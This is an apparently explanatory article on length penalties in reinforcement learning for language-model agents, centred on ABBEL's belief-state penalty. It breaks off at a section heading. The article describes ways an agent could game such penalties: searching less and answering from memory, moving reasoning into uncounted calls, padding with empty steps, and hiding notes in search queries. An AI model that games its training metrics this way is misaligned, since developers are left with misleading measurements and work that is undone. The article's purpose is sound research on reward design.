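# Metric gaming under length penalties: how AI agents meet a limit on memory or reasoning length by moving the work elsewhere

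## What length penalties count and what they are meant to achieve

A length penalty is an amount that developers subtract from a language model's training signal, and it grows with the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in some part of the model's output. Developers use length penalties because long output is slow and expensive to produce, and because models trained by trial and error often write more than a task needs. The token count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want, which is economy. A model can lower the count without becoming more economical, for instance by doing the same work where the penalty does not apply. Researchers call this metric gaming, which means improving a measured number in a way that undermines its purpose.

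### Agents and the cost of a long context

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step, the model writes an action, such as a search query, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. A trajectory is one complete attempt, from the first action to the final answer. The model's context is the text available to it at a given step. In the simplest design, the context holds the instructions and every earlier action and result, so it grows with each step.

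*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems that growth causes. The graphics processors that run the model must hold data for every token in the context, so memory use rises in proportion to its length. Computation can rise with the square of the length, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, although storing intermediate results reduces this. If each step adds 500 tokens, the context holds 10,000 tokens after twenty steps, but a model that reprocesses the whole context at every step has processed 105,000 in total. Irrelevant text also makes the model reason worse, even when the fact it needs is still in the context.

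Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which adds to the cost, and much of it can be redundant. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured a small reasoning model that wrote an average of 5,560 tokens per problem in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, while ordinary models can solve many such problems in under 1,000. Users mostly notice the wait. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) calls response time the essential goal in real applications, but finds that most projects leave it out of their results because it depends on the hardware, the software and the size of the model. Token counts are much easier to compare between laboratories, which helps explain why so many projects report them.

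An agent can also save tokens by not looking things up. If asked "Who is the mayor of Paris?", it can search the web, read the results and answer from them, which uses several hundred tokens. It can also answer at once from parametric knowledge, meaning facts stored in the model's weights during training. This uses almost no tokens, and the answer is right as long as the office has not changed hands since the model's training data ended.

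### From a reward to an advantage

Developers train agents like these with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour in well-scored attempts more likely. Many projects use an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the program compares the attempts with one another. The result of the comparison is the advantage of each trajectory:

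advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group has two trajectories. One searches for the mayor of Paris and answers correctly, using 800 tokens. The other answers from memory in 100 tokens and names a former mayor. The rewards are 1 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes searching more likely and answering from memory less likely.

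A length penalty of 0.0005 per token comes to 0.4 for the search and 0.05 for the remembered answer. If the developer subtracts it before normalising the rewards (subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation), the rewards become 0.6 and −0.05. The advantages are still +1 and −1, so the penalty has no effect. If the developer normalises first and then subtracts the penalty, the advantages become 0.6 and −1.05.

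The order matters more when both answers are right. Suppose the mayor has not changed, so memory and search both give the correct answer. With the penalty inside the reward, the two trajectories score 0.6 and 0.95, which normalising converts to −1 for the search and +1 for the remembered answer. A gap of a single token would produce the same −1 and +1. With the penalty added afterwards, both trajectories start at zero and end at −0.4 and −0.05, so a small difference in length stays small. Larger groups reduce the effect when right and wrong answers are mixed. When every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even trivial differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect for correctness. When nearly all the answers in a group are right, or nearly all wrong,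 the standard deviation is small and the advantages are large. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) points out that only differences within the group count, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the advantages.

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) chose the later position in *ABBEL* for this reason. Their agent carries forward a written summary of what it has learned, called a belief state, and they penalise the length of the longest one in each trajectory. They add the penalty at its raw size after normalising the advantages for task success, so it weighs less against success as the summaries get shorter. Every token in a trajectory receives the same advantage. This matters for metric gaming because the penalty measures only the summary, but the resulting signal also strengthens or weakens whatever else the agent did on that attempt, including its decisions about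 whether to search.

A penalty inside the reward can also cost accuracy. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analysed a common version in which a right answer earns 1 minus a small amount γ per token and a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length. Write p for the share of right answers in the group. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a right answer is

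(1 − p) − γ × (its length − p × average length of the right answers)

If half the answers are right and the right ones average 1,000 tokens, the formula compares each of them with 500 tokens, so it penalizes even a right answer of average length. Peng and colleagues call this dilution and think it partly explains the drop in accuracy they measured. It cannot be the full explanation under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels this effect completely when the right answers are all equally long. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this penalty cut its output from 1,683 tokens to 421, and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. The same model reached 85.1% with 1,921 tokens when trained without a penalty under a closely related algorithm. Peng and colleagues propose computing separate advantages for accuracy and length, and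 comparing lengths only among right answers.

### Three penalties on reasoning length

The simplest way to press on length is a hard limit. In ThinkPrune, Hou and colleagues cut off the model's output after L tokens and score what remains:

reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, otherwise 0

The limit covers the reasoning and the answer together. A correct answer that comes after the limit gets the same reward as a wrong one, and an answer within the limit gets no extra reward for being shorter. Hou and colleagues tightened the limit in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Across four mathematics tests, one small model's average fell from 10,355 tokens per answer to 3,574, while its accuracy rose slightly from 56.8% to 57.4%. The final average exceeds the last training limit because the tests allowed up to 32,768 tokens, and the model still used far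 more than 2,000 on hard problems.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead state a target in the prompt, with an instruction of the form "Think for N tokens", and charge for missing it in either direction:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |N − output length|

They drew N at random between 100 and 4,000 and set α to 0.0003, so a miss of 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. At that rate a right answer that overshoots its target by 3,500 tokens scores −0.05, slightly less than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. A second version of the reward, for use when N is a maximum, removes that possibility by multiplying correctness and length together:

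reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × [α × (N − output length) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1]

When the reward sets a maximum length, a wrong answer earns nothing even if it is within the limit, and a right answer earns more the further it is below the maximum. The Korean company Naver used both rewards to train a reasoning model, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). It trained the model for about 300 rounds with the exact target and then about 100 with the maximum, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

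The third penalty needs no number from the developer. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compare each answer with the shortest and longest answers that the model gave to the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

A right answer receives λ as a bonus or a penalty on top of its reward for correctness. A wrong answer receives λ only when λ is negative, so it never gets a bonus for being short. λ is 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and also for answers of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens. The pressure to shorten answers therefore continues as long as they differ in length, whereas a hard limit adds no pressure once the answers fit. Kimi Team and colleagues compare rewards with the group average but do not divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, so the differences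 are not stretched a second time.

These designs are still widely used. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained the same models with all three to compare their effects on written reasoning.

### Peak tokens

For agents that work over many steps, the usual measure of memory is peak tokens, which Zhou and colleagues introduced with their agent MEM1. It is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that the model handles at any single step of a trajectory, leaving out the fixed system prompt:

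peak tokens = the maximum, over all steps, of (input tokens + output tokens)

The maximum is a sensible proxy for memory use, since the hardware must have room for the largest step. MEM1 keeps the maximum low without a length term in its reward. At each step, the agent rewrites a combined record of its notes and reasoning, and the software deletes the older text.

The measure leaves out how many steps there were, how many tokens the model processed in total, how long the task took and what the agent stored outside its context. Zhou and colleagues also report time and accuracy, and their results show how far these can part from the peak. They gave each agent several questions to answer in one task:

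| Questions in task | Agent | Correct answers per task | Peak tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full history | 0.27 | 1,960 | 4.6 |
| 2 | MEM1 | 0.71 | 640 | 6.5 |
| 8 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full history | 0.87 | 4,950 | 13.9 |
| 8 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with A-MEM | 1.13 | 1,860 | 53.7 |
| 8 | MEM1 | 1.87 | 801 | 8.7 |
| 16 | MEM1 | 1.97 | 1,040 | 8.7 |
| 16 | Search-R1 | 0.009 | 2,090 | 4.8 |

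On tasks with two questions, MEM1's peak is a third of that of an ordinary model of the same size. MEM1 takes 40% longer but gets far more answers right. On tasks with eight questions, A-MEM, which keeps notes in an external database, has less than half the ordinary model's peak but takes almost four times as long. In a separate test on single questions, a version of MEM1 trained to imitate example trajectories had a peak 30% below the ordinary model's but needed nearly three times the computation, by the researchers' estimate.

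MEM1 spends the same time on sixteen questions as on eight and gets barely more of them right, which suggests that it did little of the additional work. This may partly explain why its memory curve is nearly flat. On sixteen questions, Search-R1, a search agent trained on single questions, finishes fastest and gets almost nothing right. Some of its failures may be due to format, because a task scores zero when the number of answers does not match the number of questions. But it takes only 4.8 seconds for sixteen questions, against 4.1 for two, which is probably too little time for sixteen searches.

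### Saving work, moving it and dropping it

A token count can fall for different reasons. In a real saving, the agent does the same work in fewer tokens, for example by no longer restating the problem or by condensing a page of search results into the one line it needs. With moved work, the agent still does the work but in an uncounted channel, which is any place where it can do or store work without raising the penalised number. A dropped task is work the agent no longer does, such as a search it skips or a question it leaves unanswered.

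The formula determines which channels go uncounted. ThinkPrune's limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, so moving text from one to the other gains nothing. A penalty on the reasoning alone would leave the answer uncounted. An agent measured on peak tokens can still add steps or use external storage, and a penalty on an agent's summary does not count the reasoning the agent writes outside it.

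Whether a move counts as gaming depends on what the developer wanted to save. If an agent takes twice as many steps but halves its peak memory use, it has done what the penalty was for when the developer's graphics processors run out of memory, but it may have saved nothing for a developer who pays by the token. Lidayan and colleagues state that their penalty targets memory, so their agent does not defeat its purpose by making two model calls per step, where MEM1 makes one. They also report token use. On sixteen questions, MEM1 did not generate significantly fewer tokens per step than their agent, but it took in 23% fewer input tokens, which are cheaper to process than generated ones.

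An agent that correctly names the mayor of Paris from memory instead of searching is harder to classify. If the developer wants correct answers at the lowest price, the agent has made a real saving. But if the developer wants answers based on a current source, the agent has not done the task, and a reward that checks only correctness will not penalize it until the mayor changes and the remembered answer becomes wrong.

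## A penalty on the longest memory in a question-answering agent

Lidayan and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they trained ABBEL to answer questions with a search tool. They penalised the longest belief state in each trajectory, and in an appendix to the December 2025 version of their paper they warned that the agent may respond by searching less and answering from parametric knowledge. In their 2026 revision, they no longer mention this strategy and report that the penalty cuts peak tokens by up to 30% with little loss of accuracy.

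### Two model calls at every step

Most agents call the model once per step, but ABBEL calls it twice. In the action call, the model receives the task instructions and its current belief state and chooses an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result. In the belief call, the model receives the instructions, the old belief state, the action and the result, and writes a new belief state. The next action call receives only the instructions and this new belief state. The model can reason in writing during either call, but the software discards that reasoning when the call ends.

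In one game of Wordle, where the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word, DeepSeek R1's belief state ruled out the letters C, O, N and Y and said that the word contained an R, but not in second place. The model guessed STARE and learned that A and R were in the right places and that S, T and E were not in the word. Its next belief state listed all seven excluded letters and put A third and R fourth, with no record of the earlier guesses, which the model did not need.

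Because the belief state is separate from the reasoning, a developer can penalize the length of either one alone. MEM1 carries its reasoning forward as its memory, so a penalty on that memory would also discourage the model from reasoning.

The second call also uses reasoning tokens, so an agent with a smaller memory can reason more in total. Lidayan and colleagues compared ABBEL with agents that kept the full history, using untrained frontier models and only tasks where both designs succeeded about equally often. With ABBEL, DeepSeek R1 wrote 62% fewer reasoning tokens when choosing actions and 24% fewer per step overall, because it no longer had to work out the state of the game from the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasoned less about its actions, but its total reasoning per step rose by 48%, judging by the available summaries of its reasoning.

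Rewarding success alone does nothing to keep belief states short. After fifteen turns of Twenty Questions in which the answer was "waistcoat", Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief state contained a numbered list of fifteen facts and several paragraphs about its failed guesses. Belief states can also grow longer during training, as they did when Lidayan and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the code of a three-character lock.

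### The task

The question-answering task comes from Zhou and colleagues. The agent receives a list of questions, searches a database of documents one query at a time, and then gives all its answers together. Each search returns the first 100 words of the three most relevant documents. The score, which is also the training reward, is the number of answers that exactly match the stored text.

Lidayan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks with two questions and at most six steps, then tested it on up to sixteen questions and twenty steps. The agent must answer at its last step, so it can make at most five searches in training, or 2.5 per question, and nineteen in the sixteen-question test, or about 1.2 per question. Many of the questions need two pieces of information, so the agent cannot look everything up on the longest tasks.

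The reward does not depend on where an answer came from. The stored answers are also fixed, so a remembered answer that was right at the start of training stays right, whereas a mayor's name could go out of date. A language model can easily answer some of the questions unaided, such as which modern country has Sarajevo as its capital.

### The price of a long belief state

The 2026 revision defines the peak belief penalty as

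penalty = −k × max(0, tokens in the longest belief state − T)

with k set to 0.01 and T to 400 tokens. The threshold T marks an acceptable length, below which the agent should have no reason to compress further, and k sets the price of memory relative to success.

Lidayan and colleagues add the penalty after normalisation and leave the lengths unscaled, whereas the Kimi k1.5 reward divides by the range between the shortest and longest answer. They found such precautions important because over-compressed belief states significantly harmed performance.

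At these settings, the length penalty can cancel the advantage a trajectory earns for better answers. Each training group has only two trajectories, so the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the gap between their scores. The penalty subtracts 2 from the advantage of a trajectory whose longest belief state is 600 tokens. If the better trajectory reaches that length and the worse one avoids the penalty by staying within 400 tokens, both end at −1. When the two trajectories score the same, which must happen often when the only possible scores are 0, 1 and 2, both start at zero and any difference in their advantages comes from the penalty.

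The appendix to the revision describes a different calculation. It subtracts the average longest belief state of the whole training batch from each trajectory's longest belief state, and uses 400 only to switch the penalty on or off. The penalty is zero if the length does not exceed 400 "for either trajectory in the group", which leaves unclear whether one long belief state is enough to switch it on for both. Suppose it is, and a pair has longest belief states of 150 and 450 tokens in a batch that averages 200. The two trajectories receive 0 and −0.5 under the formula, but +0.5 and −2.5 under the appendix's calculation. The shorter one then earns a bonus, and the gap between them is six times as wide.

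Another setting suggests that the appendix describes what Lidayan and colleagues ran. They apply the penalty only to trajectories with a valid belief state, so that the agent cannot gain by writing an empty one. This exemption matters only under the appendix's rule, which would otherwise give an empty belief state a bonus, whereas the formula would give it zero anyway. An agent that answers at the first step, before any belief call, is presumably exempt too, so it receives neither a bonus nor a penalty.

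### Results with and without the penalty

All the agents in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the figures for trained agents are averages over three training runs. The MEM1 row shows a version that Lidayan and colleagues trained themselves, because the original MEM1 started from a different model and used a different training algorithm.

| Agent | Correct of 2 | Peak tokens | Correct of 8 | Peak tokens | Correct of 16 | Peak tokens |
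|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, trained | 0.80 | 1,890 | 2.69 | 6,775 | 3.63 | 9,613 |
| MEM1, retrained | 0.75 | 712 | 1.80 | 961 | 2.47 | 1,086 |
| ABBEL, untrained | 0.53 | 685 | 1.28 | 867 | 1.62 | 946 |
| ABBEL, trained without penalty | 0.73 | 694 | 2.34 | 915 | 3.44 | 1,039 |
| ABBEL, trained with penalty | 0.67 | 632 | 2.13 | 713 | 3.45 | 729 |

With sixteen questions, the penalty lowers peak tokens by 30% and leaves the score unchanged. With eight questions, it lowers peak tokens by 22% and the score by 9%. With two, it lowers them by 9% and 8%. Each drop in score is about twice its standard error (the uncertainty from variation between runs), so with three runs per agent the drops are only suggestive.

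In the paper's main comparison, ABBEL with the penalty performs 40% better than MEM1 on sixteen questions and uses 33% less memory. Most of the memory saving comes from the penalty. The accuracy gain comes from the two-call design or some other difference between the agents, because ABBEL without the penalty already gets 39% more answers right than MEM1 at nearly the same peak memory. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that shorter memories may be easier to reason over. If so, ABBEL's memories were already short enough without the penalty, which more than halved the longest belief states but didn't raise the score.

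On sixteen questions, the agent with the full history uses 13 times as many tokens as the penalised ABBEL, and its small lead in score is within the variation between runs. On eight questions its lead is larger, 2.69 to 2.13. Every agent gets fewer than a quarter of the sixteen questions right, so two agents could easily reach the same score in different ways.

Belief states of more than 400 tokens seem to have been uncommon in training. A 300-word search result comes to roughly 400 tokens, and the belief call must hold that text along with the old belief state, the new one and any reasoning. On two-question tasks, the largest call averaged about 690 tokens, both before training and after training without the penalty. That leaves fewer than 300 tokens for everything else, so the longest belief state in a typical trajectory was well below the threshold.

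The sixteen-question results suggest the same thing. The penalty cut the largest call there by 310 tokens. If the old and new belief states shrank equally and nothing else changed, each would have lost about 155 tokens. That is more than half of each state, so each would have started with fewer than about 310.

The penalty must have affected some trajectories, because the difference on sixteen questions is far larger than the variation between runs. It probably affected a minority with unusually long belief states. Under the appendix's rule, a few such cases could have a strong effect, since a belief state 250 tokens above the batch average receives a penalty of 2.5. If long belief states result from long searches, the penalized trajectories were those in which the agent had looked up the most.

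Peak tokens leaves out reasoning in the agent's smaller calls. On sixteen questions, the penalised agent generated an average of 117 tokens per belief call and 89 per action call, compared with 190 and 77 for the untrained agent. The penalty does not count reasoning in the action call, so the agent could move work there. But the penalised agent's action-call average has a standard error of 43 because the three runs differed widely, and Lidayan and colleagues do not give per-call averages for ABBEL trained without the penalty. Counting input and output, action calls are also about 590 tokens smaller than belief calls on average, so reasoning there could grow considerably before it raised the peak.

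### Why the agent might search less

The warning in the December 2025 appendix is based on the fact that each search gives the agent more facts to carry, which lengthens the belief state and increases the penalty. Of two trajectories with the same score, the one with fewer searches therefore tends to get the higher advantage. Training then reinforces the decision to stop searching as well as the shorter summary. The agent can then supply the missing answers from parametric knowledge, which takes up no room in the belief state until the agent writes it there.

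Suppose two trajectories both answer two questions correctly. The first makes five searches, and its longest belief state is 450 tokens. The second makes one search, recalls the rest without searching, and never exceeds 150 tokens. The formula gives the first −0.5 and the second 0. An agent that shifts from the first approach to the second lowers the penalised number without learning to store the same findings in fewer words.

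Lidayan and colleagues wrote only that the model "may" do this. In the revision, they still argue that gathering more information may require longer belief states, so a step-matched penalty, which takes the number of steps into account, might be more effective. But they drop the December 2025 version's description of how the agent could game the penalty, and say only that the penalty may be unfair to a thorough agent. That unfairness creates the incentive to game the penalty, so the milder wording does not remove the problem, and the revision contains no test that would rule it out.

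The revision does not report how many searches each agent made, or how well the trained agents score when they cannot search. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine in detail how training on belief states affects which actions the agents choose. Those actions include searching, so the evidence for suppressed search is only indirect.

Some of that evidence comes from the scores. With a limit of twenty steps, an agent can make about 2.4 searches per question on eight-question tasks, nearly as many as in training, but only 1.2 on sixteen-question tasks. If the penalised agent had learned to search less, it would lose most on tasks where the limit leaves room for more searches, and it does fall behind on two and eight questions but not on sixteen. If it were instead leaving useful facts out of its belief states, it should lose most on sixteen questions, where there is most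 to remember. Reduced searching therefore fits the scores slightly better, but the pattern could also be chance, or shorter belief states might help on the longest tasks by just enough to hide a loss.

Either explanation fits the training times. Training on four graphics processors took about 20 hours with the penalty and 24 without it. Lidayan and colleagues attribute the difference to shorter belief states, but fewer searches would also have shortened training. In the lock game, a different addition to the training saved time, and they credit that saving to both shorter belief states and fewer steps.

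MEM1's training shows that an agent can cut back on searching even without a length penalty. Zhou and colleagues report in an appendix that around round 150 of training on two-question tasks, the number of valid searches began to drop sharply while the reward kept rising. They think the agent had found a shortcut. An answer in the wrong format scores zero, and an agent that searches less has fewer chances to break the format. After round 200, the searches increased again and the reward rose faster.

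A low search count in the penalised ABBEL would therefore not be enough to show that the penalty caused it. The count would have to be compared with the unpenalised agent's at the same stage of training. MEM1 presumably returned to searching because searching produced more right answers, and a penalty on the length of the resulting notes would weaken that incentive.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of MEM1 that lost a point, and had its turn ended, whenever it misused the required format. Its peak fell by about 20%, from 640 tokens to 515, but its score on two questions also fell, from 0.709 to 0.466. Judged by peak tokens alone, the worse agent would rank higher. They suspect that the rule kept the agent from exploring better ways to reason.

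### What the sample belief states contain

The revision includes a few belief states from the sixteen-question test. One, from ABBEL trained without the penalty, is about 130 words long. It records one finding, that James Madison was the fourth US president and commander-in-chief in the War of 1812, and lists fourteen things still to be found, including the planet with the moons Phobos and Deimos and the hand that holds the Statue of Liberty's torch. It omits the Sarajevo question.

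Most of that text is redundant, because the agent needs the questions in its instructions at every call anyway. Dropping the list is a real saving. The sample from the penalised agent has about 34 words and no such list, and Lidayan and colleagues present it as the result of the penalty. If the sample is typical, much of the reduction in length may have removed nothing the agent needed.

The samples also complicate the first step of the argument about searching. When a belief state lists open questions, a search can replace the description of a missing fact with the fact itself, which hardly changes the length. Once the agent has dropped the list, only findings remain, and each new one adds length. The agent would then have the strongest incentive to search less after it had made the easy cuts, provided its belief states were still long enough for the penalty to apply.

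The penalised sample contains an error. One question asks whether the building at 200 West Street is taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue. Both are in Manhattan, and they are 749 and 628 feet tall respectively. The belief state instead records that "the building at 110 West 7th Street", a 388-foot office block in Tulsa, Oklahoma, is taller than 888 7th Avenue. This is false, but it would still lead the agent to the correct answer, "yes", and the exact-match score would give it full credit.

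The mistake seems more likely to have come from searching than from remembering. The Tulsa building has its own Wikipedia article, and a search for an address with "West" in it could easily have returned that article. The agent may then have confused the two buildings when it summarized the result. It could not have noticed the mistake afterward, because the software had deleted the search result and kept only the summary.

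One example cannot show how often this happens or whether the penalty makes it more likely. Agents without a length penalty make similar mistakes. In the sample from the retrained MEM1, the agent infers from the films' release years that one film's director is older than another's. In a game of Mastermind, DeepSeek R1 invented feedback from an earlier turn and excluded the correct code from its belief state.

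Final scores are a weak measure of the quality of belief states, and nothing else in the training on this task checked them. For other tasks, Lidayan and colleagues developed belief grading, an extra reward for what a belief state contains. They did not use it here because ABBEL already matched the agent with the full history.

The results with belief grading show that length is a poor guide to quality. In the lock game, the grader compared each belief state with the digits still possible at each position of the code. Wrong guesses fell from 10.8 to 9.0 per game, and peak tokens fell from 1,050 to 800. In a programming task where the agent questions a simulated user before writing code, the grader rewarded belief states from which the model could reconstruct the user's latest reply. The share of tests passed rose from 45.5% to 47.9%, but peak tokens also rose, from 420 to 601. A length penalty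 on the programming task would have discouraged this increase in tokens, even though it accompanied better code.

### The last action as a place for notes

The belief call receives the agent's last action along with the result, but the peak belief penalty does not count the text of that action. An agent could therefore use a search query to carry an uncounted note, such as a conclusion it had just reached, into the call that writes its next belief state.

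However, the agent can use its queries as extra memory only in a limited way. The action call sees only the instructions and the current belief state, so a fact from an earlier search can reach the query only if the belief state already contains it. The agent therefore cannot use queries to keep search results out of its belief states. It could put in the query something it had worked out or remembered during the action call, but this note would last only one step unless the agent copied it into the new belief state, where the penalty would count it. A long note would also probably spoil the search, and its tokens would still count towards the peak. Lidayan and colleagues report no case of an agent using its queries this way.

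## Comparing lengths at the same step of the task

Besides warning about reduced searching, Lidayan and colleagues suggested that the measure "should instead control for the step at which the agent is at", since an agent that has searched more has more to record. They gave no formula for this in that version or in the revision, and they did not train an agent with it. Other researchers published related penalties in 2026, but none of those described below compares a memory's length with the normal length at the same step.

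The problem this remedy addresses does seem to occur in practice. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) compares training methods on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents to search. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent took 5.41 turns per question and got 29.5% of the questions right. With a length penalty, it took 4.66 turns and got 22.6% right. The drop in turns may not have caused the drop in accuracy, because an agent trained with one of the distillation methods took only 4.93 turns and still got 29.6% right. The experiment also used a different penalty from ABBEL's, which applies to the longest belief state. But it does show a search agent taking fewer steps under a length penalty, which nobody has measured for ABBEL.

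### A thorough search against a short guess

The trajectories in this example are invented, while the scale of 0.01 and the threshold of 400 tokens are ABBEL's. Trajectory A searches five times, its longest belief state is 700 tokens, and its answer is right. Trajectory B searches once, never exceeds 150 tokens, and guesses wrong. Normalising the rewards gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. The penalty then changes them to

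A: +1 − 0.01 × (700 − 400) = −2

B: −1 − 0 = −1

Training makes both trajectories less likely, but it penalizes A more, so the wrong guess becomes more likely relative to the successful search. The batch-average calculation in ABBEL's appendix gives a worse result. If the average is 300 tokens, A ends at −3 and B at +0.5, so training reinforces the wrong guess.

If both answers are right, perhaps because B remembered the fact, the penalty alone determines their scores, and A ends at −3 and B at 0. The −3 applies to A's five decisions to search as well as to its notes.

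A developer could try to fix this by changing the scale or the threshold. With a scale below about 0.0067, A would still score higher than B when B is wrong, but when both are right, B would score higher at any scale above zero. Raising the threshold to 700 tokens would remove A's penalty, but it would also let an agent write 700 tokens of notes after a single search without penalty.

### A normal length for each step

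A step-matched penalty replaces the single threshold with a curve. Write b(t) for the length of the belief state after step t, and m(t) for the length that is normal at that step:

penalty = −k × the largest value, over all steps, of max(0, b(t) − m(t))

Suppose the norm is 180 tokens after one search and rises by 135 with each further search, reaching 720 after five. If A's belief states after its five searches are 160, 290, 430, 560 and 700 tokens long, each is within its norm. B's 150 tokens are also within the norm for one search. Neither trajectory is penalized, so A scores +1 and B scores −1.

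The curve is also stricter than the threshold when that is useful. An agent that writes 350 tokens after its first search receives a penalty of 1.7 under the curve and none under the threshold.

When both answers are right, A and B both end at zero. The penalty no longer discourages searching, but nothing encourages it either, so the agent keeps searching as much or as little as it did before. Other pressures can still reduce searching. MEM1, for example, searched less for a while during training, apparently to avoid format errors. A developer who wants answers from current sources has to reward that separately, for instance by comparing the agent's number of searches with the minimum needed.

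The formula also still penalizes searching slightly, because it takes the largest excess over all steps, and a longer trajectory has more chances to produce a large one. If each belief state had an independent one-in-ten chance of exceeding its norm, a trajectory with one search would incur a penalty 10% of the time and a trajectory with five searches 41% of the time. Real belief states are not independent, since the agent writes each one from the last, so the true gap is probably smaller. Averaging the excess over the steps would remove this extra penalty, but it would give little weight to a single very long belief state, and the longest belief state determines peak memory.

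Step-matching also has a more basic conflict with the purpose of ABBEL's penalty, which was to save memory. On the curve above, the allowance after nineteen searches is 2,610 tokens. A developer whose hardware has room for only 1,000 needs a fixed ceiling, whatever the agent has found out, and near that ceiling the agent again has an incentive to stop searching. Step-matching therefore suits developers who object to wordy notes but not those who are short of memory.

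The right curve also depends on the task and the model. When Lidayan and colleagues tested frontier models on games, belief states often levelled off after a few steps, and in some games they shrank as the models ruled out possibilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief states kept growing in Twenty Questions and in a city-guessing game. A rising norm would allow most of these agents more length than they needed. In the question-answering task, the norm would also have to depend on the number of questions, because an agent that lists its open questions starts with a long belief state.

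### Empty steps

If each step increases the allowance, an agent can take extra steps just to raise it. Suppose an agent needs three useful searches, which leave it with 600 tokens of notes. The norm after three steps is 450, so it receives a penalty of 1.5. If it makes two pointless searches first, it reaches 600 tokens at step five, where the norm is 720, and receives no penalty. The pointless searches have to come first because later steps cannot cancel an earlier excess.

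In ABBEL's training, this trick would use up a large share of the agent's searches, since it has at most five for two questions. On longer tasks the share would be smaller, but the developer would still have to run the extra computation. In the sixteen-question test, the penalised ABBEL read about 1,800 tokens and wrote about 206 at each step. Two empty steps would therefore process about 4,000 tokens to gain room for 270, and the peak token count would not reflect this extra processing.

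Agents take empty steps even when they gain nothing by them. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found that 42.6% of Kimi-K2-Instruct's tool calls on BrowseComp-Plus were repetitive. Lidayan and colleagues found that in ABBEL, when a simulated customer replied "I'm not sure", the agent sometimes left its belief state unchanged, so it had no record of the question and asked it again. Training could therefore lead to empty steps just by no longer discouraging them.

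The obvious defence is to count only steps that produce something new. Yi and colleagues deduct 0.4 when their search agent makes the same call twice in a row, but an agent could avoid the deduction by changing a word in the query. *T²PO* (2026) lists "void turn filtering" among the established techniques for stabilising training. This technique removes attempts that contain a turn with no usable action, but a pointless, well-formed search would pass the filter.

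Agents can also change how much they do in one step. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to complete everyday digital tasks by writing short programs, and limited the number of steps. With a limit of ten steps, three of the trained agents made about 1.9 calls to other software per step. With a limit of 32, they made about 1.5 to 1.6, and an agent trained only on success made about one. Packing calls together was a sensible response to that limit. A step-matched penalty would instead encourage agents to spread the same calls over more steps. ABBEL limits this problem by allowing one query per step, but most coding agents have no such rule.

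### Where the norm comes from

A developer could compute the norm from the current batch, as the average length of all belief states at the same step. The averages for late steps would then come from very little data. Lidayan and colleagues used a batch size of 16 and two attempts per task, or 32 trajectories if the batch counts tasks. If half the trajectories stopped after each search, only two would write a fifth belief state. If only one did, its belief state would set the average and could be any length without penalty. Trajectories that last this long are also unusual, because the agent has typically failed to find what it needed. Training that ends after five searches also provides no norm for later ones, and the test allows nineteen.

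An average also changes with the length of the model's output. All the trajectories in a batch come from the same model, so if it starts to write 200 more tokens at every step, the average rises by 200 and no trajectory is penalized for the increase. If belief states get shorter, the average falls too, and the pressure to shorten them continues even after the agent begins to drop useful facts. The Kimi k1.5 reward has the same property, since it always compares answers with the shortest and longest in their group.

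Freezing the norm stops it from drifting but also fixes it at the lengths typical of the model it was measured on, including any redundancy. A norm measured on ABBEL without a penalty would allow redundant lists of open questions, so the penalty would do little to reduce length. A developer could instead let the norm fall during training, but only to a set minimum. The 400-token switch in ABBEL's appendix works roughly like such a minimum, though it is the same at every step.

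Lidayan and colleagues had already built a comparison that avoids most of these difficulties, but they used it to measure quality rather than length. In belief grading, they took a belief state from a trajectory, had the model write a second one from the same input, and compared the two grades. They kept the grades out of the trajectory's own reward because an agent could otherwise collect more grades by solving the task slowly, which is the empty-step problem.

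A length comparison could work the same way. Both belief states would follow from the same earlier notes, query and result, so the number of searches wouldn't affect the comparison. The training signal would also apply only to how the agent writes the belief state, not to its decision to search. Each comparison would require an extra model call, and the content would still need a grade, since otherwise the agent could win by leaving out information.

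### Allowances for turns

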